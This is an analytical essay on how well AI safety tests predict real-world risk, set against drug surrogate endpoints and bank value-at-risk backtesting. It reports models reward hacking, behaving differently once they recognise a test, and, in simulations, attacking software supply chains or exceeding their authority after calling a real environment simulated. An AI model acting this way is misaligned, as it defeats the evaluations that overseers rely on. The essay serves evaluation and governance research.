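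Rare failures are even harder to measure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The mismatch term is therefore unquantified for catastrophic harm, and the developer has to rely on tests designed to provoke the failure.

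Outsiders can repeat the exercise with public data, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. In a separate account of this work, OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

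### Forecasts for agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They had a GPT-5.4-based judge try to pick the real ending from a real and a simulated ending to the same task. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model got access to the original task record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

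This result is reassuring, but the test is only a diagnostic. A rare difference the judge missed could still change how often an agent does something dangerous.

OpenAI now includes the method in its system cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio can be right even if both rates are wrong. If the simulation missed two thirds of each model's failures, Astra would still receive half as many flags as Sol, but both models would misbehave three times as often as the figures suggested.

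To check such a forecast, a developer has to keep counting cases of misaligned behaviour after release. OpenAI now monitors for them in all external use in which Astra operates tools, so it is collecting the kind of data it would need.

Anthropic also raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The revision shows that the old rating was too optimistic. But neither rating has a probability attached, so readers can't calculate the size of the error or use it to set a margin for the next rating.

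### Tests that a model recognises

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test result understates the true risk. Developers therefore look for signs of evaluation awareness. They can ask a model whether a conversation looks like a test, read its written reasoning, or examine its internal activity. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. First, they asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. Second, they used a monitor to look for written reasoning in which the model stated that its alignment was being tested. Third, they counted "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight or grading.

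| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| States that it is under an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The measured rate of evaluation awareness in the same scheming tests ranges from 27% to 100%, depending on the definition. Figures in two companies' cards are therefore comparable only if both used the same measure. The table also shows that rates in simulated use are close to those in real use, so simulated use removes much of this source of mismatch. Rates in conventional tests differ enormously from those in real use on every measure except written statements in tests for reward hacking, where the rate is still 67 times as high.

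Anthropic's reports show the problem growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 it described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning will therefore miss some cases, which Anthropic acknowledges by also measuring the model's internal activity.

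The latest card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. A judge reads the results of interpretability tools, which track what a model represents internally, and scores each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

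Anthropic estimates how common this awareness is, but cheema's main complaint is that it gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. The 43% does imply a crude upper limit on the effect, by the same argument that limits the gap between a model and its compressed copy. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2% of audit transcripts. If awareness affected its choices in 43% of them, then without awareness it could have misbehaved in at most 45%. This limit holds only if the judge found every affected transcript, and it is too high to be very informative. To get a useful figure, a developer would need to measure how the model behaves in the same situations when it doesn't suspect a test.

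Outside testers have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked software supply chains in simulated environments, writing malicious code and creating fake identities to do so.

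Transformer reports the institute's caveat that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. The test could therefore overstate the risk, because a model might do things in a simulation that it would never do in reality. But the institute also pointed to past security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they exceeded their authority. A developer who doesn't know which explanation is correct can't determine the sign or size of the mismatch term. The newest model hasn't resolved this, as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

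### Elicitation and the 2025 audit

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, such as by giving it better instructions, more computing time or suitable tools. A test of dangerous abilities shows only what the model achieved with the testers' level of effort, and an attacker who works harder may get more from it. When such a test is wrong, it therefore usually underestimates the danger.

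In 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined the evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about dangerous abilities. It mainly criticized the companies for reporting strong results and concluding that their models were safe, usually without explaining how the conclusion followed. It also found signs of weak elicitation. One model scored 0.21 with one tester and 0.51 with another. In another case, better elicitation raised a score from 5% to 100%.

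Differences of this size can reverse a decision. If the threshold for extra safeguards had been 0.4, the first tester would have cleared the model and the second would have stopped it. The jump from 5% to 100% is worse, because almost no margin a developer would plausibly add to 5% would have covered it.

The European Code, published a month after the audit, requires developers to at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the tools that real users will have. They must also describe their elicitation in the report to the AI Office. But to match an attacker's skill, developers must make an assumption about that attacker, and the Code doesn't require them to report how much further effort would raise the score. They could estimate this by testing with increasing effort and reporting how fast the score rises. A score still rising at the end of testing would show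 that the reported figure was too low, while one that had stopped rising would be weak evidence that little ability remained hidden.

Outside testing has become more visible since then. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, and the Mythos 5.2 card includes a report from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Having a second tester lets readers see differences like 0.21 against 0.51, though both testers may still have fallen well short of the model's full ability.

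Developers' own figures are still hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because these depend on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

The audit's criticism about unexplained conclusions also still applies in part. In the latest biology tests, Anthropic had teams work on difficult projects with the help of Mythos 5.2, one of them on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

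- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage project, 13 said that they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have reached it. Without that number, a reader can't tell how wide the margin was or whether the next modest improvement should change the decision.

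These results also contain several mismatches that nobody has quantified. Graders estimated the time saved, and the 13 participants were judging what they could have done under conditions they didn't experience. Even if those judgments are accurate, 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share from about 54% to 96%, and this sampling error is the only error here that a reader can compute. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools. The teams might have done more with better tools, so Anthropic has disclosed an elicitation gap without quantifying it.

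### Tests with and without safeguards

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on whether its safeguards are on. For example, Fable 5.2 has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos 5.2. Testing Fable with its protections shows roughly what an ordinary user can obtain, while testing the underlying model without them shows what someone might obtain by getting around them. If only the first result is available, readers can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that the safeguards block.

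The European Code requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can estimate the gap between the two results, which shows how much the safeguards reduce the risk. But they can't tell from this how much of that protection will survive in use, because tests against known jailbreaks don't measure the risk from jailbreaks nobody has tried, just as a certified radius doesn't cover attacks outside it.

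### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A dispute in late 2026 concerned a proposed surrogate whose weaknesses a developer described before anyone had adopted it. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

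$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks. A company at the limit could stop improving the first stage and put its effort into the second. Its model would then get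 better at long, difficult tasks while its perplexity stayed the same or rose.

This disclosure is useful because it identifies the direction of the error and the pressure that would enlarge it, but it doesn't quantify the error. To turn the disclosure into a mismatch term, the companies would need to show how much ability can vary among models with the same perplexity, and how much harm can vary among models with the same ability.

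## What drug approval and bank regulation show about compulsory checks on surrogates

Drug regulators and bank supervisors also accept surrogates, but they require companies to check them against real outcomes. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size or cholesterol level, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. In banking, the surrogate is a model's estimate of how much the bank could lose in a day.

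### Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and raised mortality

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate. The researchers then randomly assigned each patient to the drug or a placebo.

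The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats, the cause of death the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

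People can misapply a measured gap between a surrogate and the true risk to new cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending the CAST result to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial didn't enrol.

### Validating a surrogate across trials

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological mechanism. The next is that patients with better surrogate readings also have better outcomes. The strongest is that, across many randomised trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Before CAST, there was a plausible mechanism linking extra heartbeats to death and a known association between the two, but no adequate trial evidence that suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths.

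Trial-level evidence can give a surrogate a mismatch term. Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. They express a drug's effect on either one as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. Suppose that past trials follow a straight line when researchers plot the logarithms of the two ratios against each other, and that 95% of new trials should fall within 0.2 of the line:

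$$\log \text{HR}_{\text{death}}=0.5\,\log \text{HR}_{\text{progression}}\pm 0.2.$$

The whole range is below zero only if $\log \text{HR}_{\text{progression}}$ is below −0.4, which means a hazard ratio below 0.67. This cut-off is called the surrogate threshold effect. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* explains that it is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can infer an effect on survival. In this example, a drug that cuts the rate of progression by more than a third should also extend life. A drug that cuts it by 20% has a predicted hazard ratio for death between 0.73 and 1.09, so it might shorten lives.

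The allowance of 0.2 is an estimated mismatch term. It applies to a new drug only if that drug resembles the earlier ones, and a drug that works in a new way may not. If the results of past trials vary widely, the threshold may be too demanding for any realistic drug to meet. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that common cancer surrogates have only a weak to moderate association with survival or quality of life.

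### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants ordinary approval based on a surrogate only if trials have validated it, as they have for LDL cholesterol and heart disease. For serious conditions with few treatments, it can grant accelerated approval based on an unvalidated surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA introduced this route in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis.

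For years, the duty to complete confirmatory trials was poorly enforced. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 government report that found 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials behind schedule. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA withdraw drugs faster and refuse approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, and by requiring companies to report progress about every 180 days.

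Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so it matters that the confirmatory trial starts early. In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA says it will generally look for a realistic completion date, sufficient progress and the start of enrolment. The FDA also expects drug labels to describe the uncertainty about clinical benefit, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, but the description need not include a number.

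Naci and colleagues examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had verified a benefit for 51 and withdrawn 16, and trials of the other 23 were continuing. But trials had shown longer survival for only 27 of the 90.

The FDA's count is higher partly because it often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes an audit by researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The audit covered 46 drug uses that had had at least five years for confirmatory trials. Of these, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. In a larger group of 48 conversions, 58% relied on tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival. Edward Cliff, who presented the audit, warned that after conversion the FDA has much less leverage to get further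 trials finished or withdraw the drug.

Survival isn't always the best test. In slow-growing cancers, later treatments can hide a drug's effect on survival, so Cliff also recommends collecting good data on quality of life. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life, although three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. About 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew.

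*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. In routine care, most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied had better outcomes than existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and comparisons outside randomised trials can mislead if healthier patients get the newer drug.

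The check removes drugs, but slowly. The FDA approved Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in a trial of 724 people, median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. Zepzelca caused fewer severe side effects, but the FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. Earlier that month, OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) reported the withdrawal of a colorectal cancer treatment that had improved neither overall nor progression-free survival.

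A late confirmatory trial is itself a warning that a drug may offer less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 approvals that were converted to full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest. The FDA's preference may also be shifting away from surrogates. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency's new draft guidance favors direct measures of clinical benefit where feasible and treats surrogates as an alternative.

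### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Banks can check their risk estimates against actual results every working day. A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss that, according to its model, it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the figure is £10 million and the bank loses £12 million in a day, that day counts as a breach. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days, or roughly a year.

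The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires banks to count these breaches if they use their own models. This is called backtesting. The Committee's *Internal models approach* uses the number of breaches to set a multiplier on the model-based capital charge, the shareholders' money that the bank must have available to absorb losses. The table combines these multipliers with probabilities from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The table's last four columns show how often a model with a given true breach rate would fall in each zone.

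| Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 5–9 (amber) | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more (red) | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The supervisor may also forbid a bank in the red zone to use its model. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. A cut-off of five breaches would reject about 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of models with twice the stated breach rate.

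The multiplier turns the measured error into a safety margin. Five breaches in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%. If daily results followed a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its value at risk by about 13% to bring that rate back to 1%, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that larger increases may be needed when extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve.

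A separate test checks for approximation error. Risk models often use simpler pricing methods than the bank's trading systems, so each trading desk must compare the daily profit-and-loss figures from the two. If the rank correlation between the two sets of figures is below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk must calculate its capital charge with the standardised approach, a formula set by the regulator, instead of its own model.

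### How banks responded

The backtest counts only losses larger than the estimate, so a bank can pass by overstating its risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) studied the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. With accurate models, losses would have exceeded the estimate about 74 times, but they did so only twice. The study attributes the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks underestimating how often losses in one business would coincide with gains in another. Like a loose bound, the banks' estimates were safe but uninformative about the true risk.

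Other banks understated their risk. Begley and colleagues found in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress. A lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs, so the banks with the least capital had the strongest reason to report one. US banks' estimates were also too cautious before the 2008 financial crisis, but during it breaches were too frequent and came in clusters. A good record in calm years was therefore weak evidence of how reliable the estimates would be in a crisis.

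These studies concern earlier versions of the rule. Governments have repeatedly delayed the current one, which is part of a reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book:

- **United States.** Regulators proposed in March 2026 to adopt the reform with changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The proposal has no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out.
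- **European Union.** The start date moved to 1 January 2027, and A&O Shearman's *EC seeks further views on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) describes a consultation on further amendments.
- **United Kingdom.** The Bank of England postponed the rules on banks' own models to 1 January 2028, according to the trade publication IFR (2025). It has since proposed changes to encourage more banks to use such models, as Pithia and Lagan, in *FRTB regulation*, explain.

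Banks can also avoid the backtest by using the standardised approach, because the check is compulsory only for banks that choose to rely on their own surrogate. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, have chosen the standardised approach. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect the latest reforms to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly.

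### Common AI failures

Compulsory checks work best when outcomes are frequent, and for common failures, AI developers have far more data than banks. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. If replies were independent, the Basel Committee's method for setting boundaries would start the amber zone at 4 cases in a sample of 100,000 and the red zone at 8, so the forecast would have failed by a wide margin.

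The people making the forecast and the people checking it also need to define failure the same way. Even a bank's daily loss was open to dispute, because fees and trades made during the day can hide or enlarge it. The Basel Committee therefore requires two calculations, one using actual results and one assuming the bank's positions stayed the same, and uses whichever gives more breaches. In medicine, the FDA and the Harvard auditors disagreed about what counted as evidence of benefit. Definitions for AI are less settled, and evaluation awareness, for example, has competing measures.

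Some AI failures, such as a false statement about which tool the model used, are visible in the conversation. Others depend on what happens afterwards. If a user follows a chatbot's medical advice and gets worse, the cause may have been the illness rather than the advice. Drug trials solve this with a comparison group, and a check on the real harm from AI advice would often need one too.

Confirmatory trials for cancer drugs are slow. The FDA gives a median of about three years from accelerated approval to confirmation, and an AI developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Banks have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Their holdings change so much over several days that the Basel Committee considers it largely meaningless to compare longer-term risk estimates with actual results. It tests one-day estimates instead, so the backtest is itself a surrogate for the longer-term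 risk that the capital charge is meant to cover.

A poor match between forecast and outcome should also have consequences. A bank with five breaches faces a higher multiplier under a published schedule, but AI developers face no comparable charge for a poor forecast. If regulators penalised only forecasts that were too low, a developer could predict a 10% failure rate for everything and escape almost every penalty. The Canadian study detected this kind of overstatement by comparing the number of breaches with the number expected, and an AI regulator could do the same for common failures.

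### Rare catastrophes

On a large service, a failure that occurs in one reply per million still happens often enough to matter, but the cases are hard to find. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

Regulators can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk by counting past catastrophes if none has happened. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, but the true chance is 5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% at the developer's figure and 60% at the true one. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence for the developer's figure, and regulators might have no clear evidence of the error until a catastrophe happened.

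Drug regulation can also miss rare harms, though on a smaller scale. The FDA acknowledges that the smaller or shorter trials behind accelerated approvals may give less information about rare or delayed side effects. Even the later trial of Zepzelca gave the drug on its own to only 240 people. A side effect that occurs in one in 1,000 patients would have had a 79% chance of not appearing in that group.

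Bank rules set a separate capital requirement for some untestable risks. When a bank has too little reliable data on a price or interest rate, the supervisor can declare it "non-modellable", and the bank must hold additional capital for it. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a risk generally doesn't count as modellable if the bank sets the model's parameters by judgement. A bank must therefore hold more capital when it relies on an assumed number than when it can support the number with data. Capital can cover a financial loss after it happens, but no reserve held by an AI developer could reverse a catastrophe that killed many people.

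## Whether developers should be required to publish mismatch terms

No law or code requires AI developers to quantify the gap between a safety surrogate and the true risk. Some researchers want companies to publish far more of the evidence behind their safety claims. Others want companies to show it to auditors or regulators, and a third group doubts that anyone can yet produce figures worth requiring. Most of them write about evidence, assumptions and test results in general, so applying their arguments to mismatch terms is an inference.

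### A sample disclosure entry

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. A developer could answer both questions in a disclosure entry of a few lines. The example below, including its figures, is invented. A company sells a filter that blocks threats of violence in online game chat.

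| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surrogate | Share of threats the filter lets through, on 2,000 test messages that annotators labelled as threats |
| Measured value | 2.0% (40 messages) |
| Mismatch term | Up to 4 percentage points, for a ceiling of 6.0% in live use |
| Status | Estimated |
| Basis | In 19 monthly audits of live chat, the miss rate was at most 4 points above the test rate |
| Assumptions | The coming months are exchangeable with the past 19; the auditors label messages correctly; a new customer's players resemble those in the audits |
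| What would falsify it | A gap of more than 4 points in three of the next 12 audits |
| Threats in code words that annotators and auditors don't recognise | Unquantified |

If the listed assumptions hold, the ranking argument from conformal prediction puts the chance of a gap above 4 points next month at no more than 1 in 20. The falsification test follows from the same argument. For three of the next 12 gaps to exceed all 19 earlier ones, the three largest gaps in 31 months must all fall in the new 12. The probability of that is at most

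$$\frac{12}{31}\times\frac{11}{30}\times\frac{10}{29}\approx 4.9\%.$$

A single breach in the year would prove little, because the chance of at least one is up to 39%.

Suppose a games company expects 10,000 threats a month and has enough moderators to handle 450 that get past its filter. Based on the measured miss rates, this filter would let through 200 and a rival with a rate of 3% would let through 300, so the company would buy the first one. But if the rival's mismatch term is only 1 point, the rival would let through at most 400, while the first filter could let through as many as 600, so only the rival is sure to stay within what the moderators can handle.

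The other lines could change the decision again. If the audits covered adult players and the company makes games for children, it can't rely on either ceiling until it runs its own audit. Nobody knows how many coded threats get through, so the company also has a reason to keep a button for reporting messages, whichever filter it buys.

### Publishing the evidence openly

Cotra (2026) argues for open publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works with the evaluator METR but writes in a personal capacity, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, so it is too early to concentrate on verifying them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

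Cotra expects several benefits. Rival companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for them to copy the methods. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one. Cotra accepts that some things will stay private. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

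The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* goes further, arguing that complete openness about research would make AI alignment much simpler to govern. At present, evaluators have to justify every piece of information before they share it.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to proposing a duty to publish mismatch terms. It proposes requiring developers to list the assumptions behind their safety tests, publish the list with a justification for each, and have outside experts review it. One such assumption is that a test of a dangerous ability is a good proxy. A model's failure on the test is reassuring only if the model would need to pass it to do the dangerous thing. For example, if a model fails to plan one step in making a weapon but another route avoids that step, the failure is little evidence that the danger is low.

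Other assumptions on their list concern future models, for example that early signs of a dangerous ability will appear long enough before the ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for models that act on their own. They argue that a developer that can't justify its assumptions should have to stop development. Their rule would require something like the "assumptions" line in the sample entry, but no value for the mismatch term.

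*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls for mandatory disclosure of the difference between a model's abilities with and without its safeguards. Companies would give the full results confidentially to approved government bodies and publish a required minimum.

### Disclosure to auditors or regulators

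In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives a developer's reasons for confidential disclosure. It says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions.

OpenAI has begun a similar programme. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Transluce's project comes closest to measuring a mismatch term. Its staff will spend six weeks finding out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*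 (2026), it describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

A regulator could also receive the evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have much of the expertise. Government bodies get the power to verify what the companies say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

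Letting auditors into a company is only a start, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But the law professor Lilian Edwards calls having auditors work alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The auditors may become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them.

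The access can also be narrower than promised. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

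Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. Anthropic let METR freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR had weaker terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

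### Objections to requiring numbers now

Some of the strongest objections to mandatory figures come from researchers who want stricter rules. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but can't put an upper limit on its abilities. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had to publish a ceiling after the first test would have had to guess, and any figure below 100% would have been wrong.

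Singer and colleagues warn more generally that AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. A format for mismatch terms designed around chatbots, for example, might fit agents badly. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that the scores themselves often have no clear meaning, since it is hard to say whether 90% on a test is excellent or merely good. Adding a margin to such a score wouldn't make its meaning clearer.

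These are good reasons not to require a value for every mismatch term, but weaker reasons not to require the other lines of the entry. After the first test of GPT-4 Turbo, a developer could truthfully have written "unquantified" next to the effect of better tools, and requiring that word doesn't take a mature science of evaluation. The case for waiting also depends on evidence accumulating in the meantime, but much of that evidence belongs to the companies.

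### Vacuous figures

Even a correct bound can mislead readers. If a system card quoted the vacuous bound for Constrained Policy Optimization, some readers could mistake it for a forecast and be alarmed, while others could notice only that the developer had a safety theorem and be reassured.

Publishing the largest possible value next to the bound would solve most of this problem. Readers who saw "at most 5,629 over the limit" beside "the largest possible total is 200" would know that the theorem guaranteed nothing and would look for the measured results. A rule could also let developers write "vacuous" instead of a number.

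Leaving out the uncertainty can mislead readers too. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report by Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

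In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version of the Risk Report had less reason to suspect this, although Anthropic had already written down the uncertainty and only needed to publish it.

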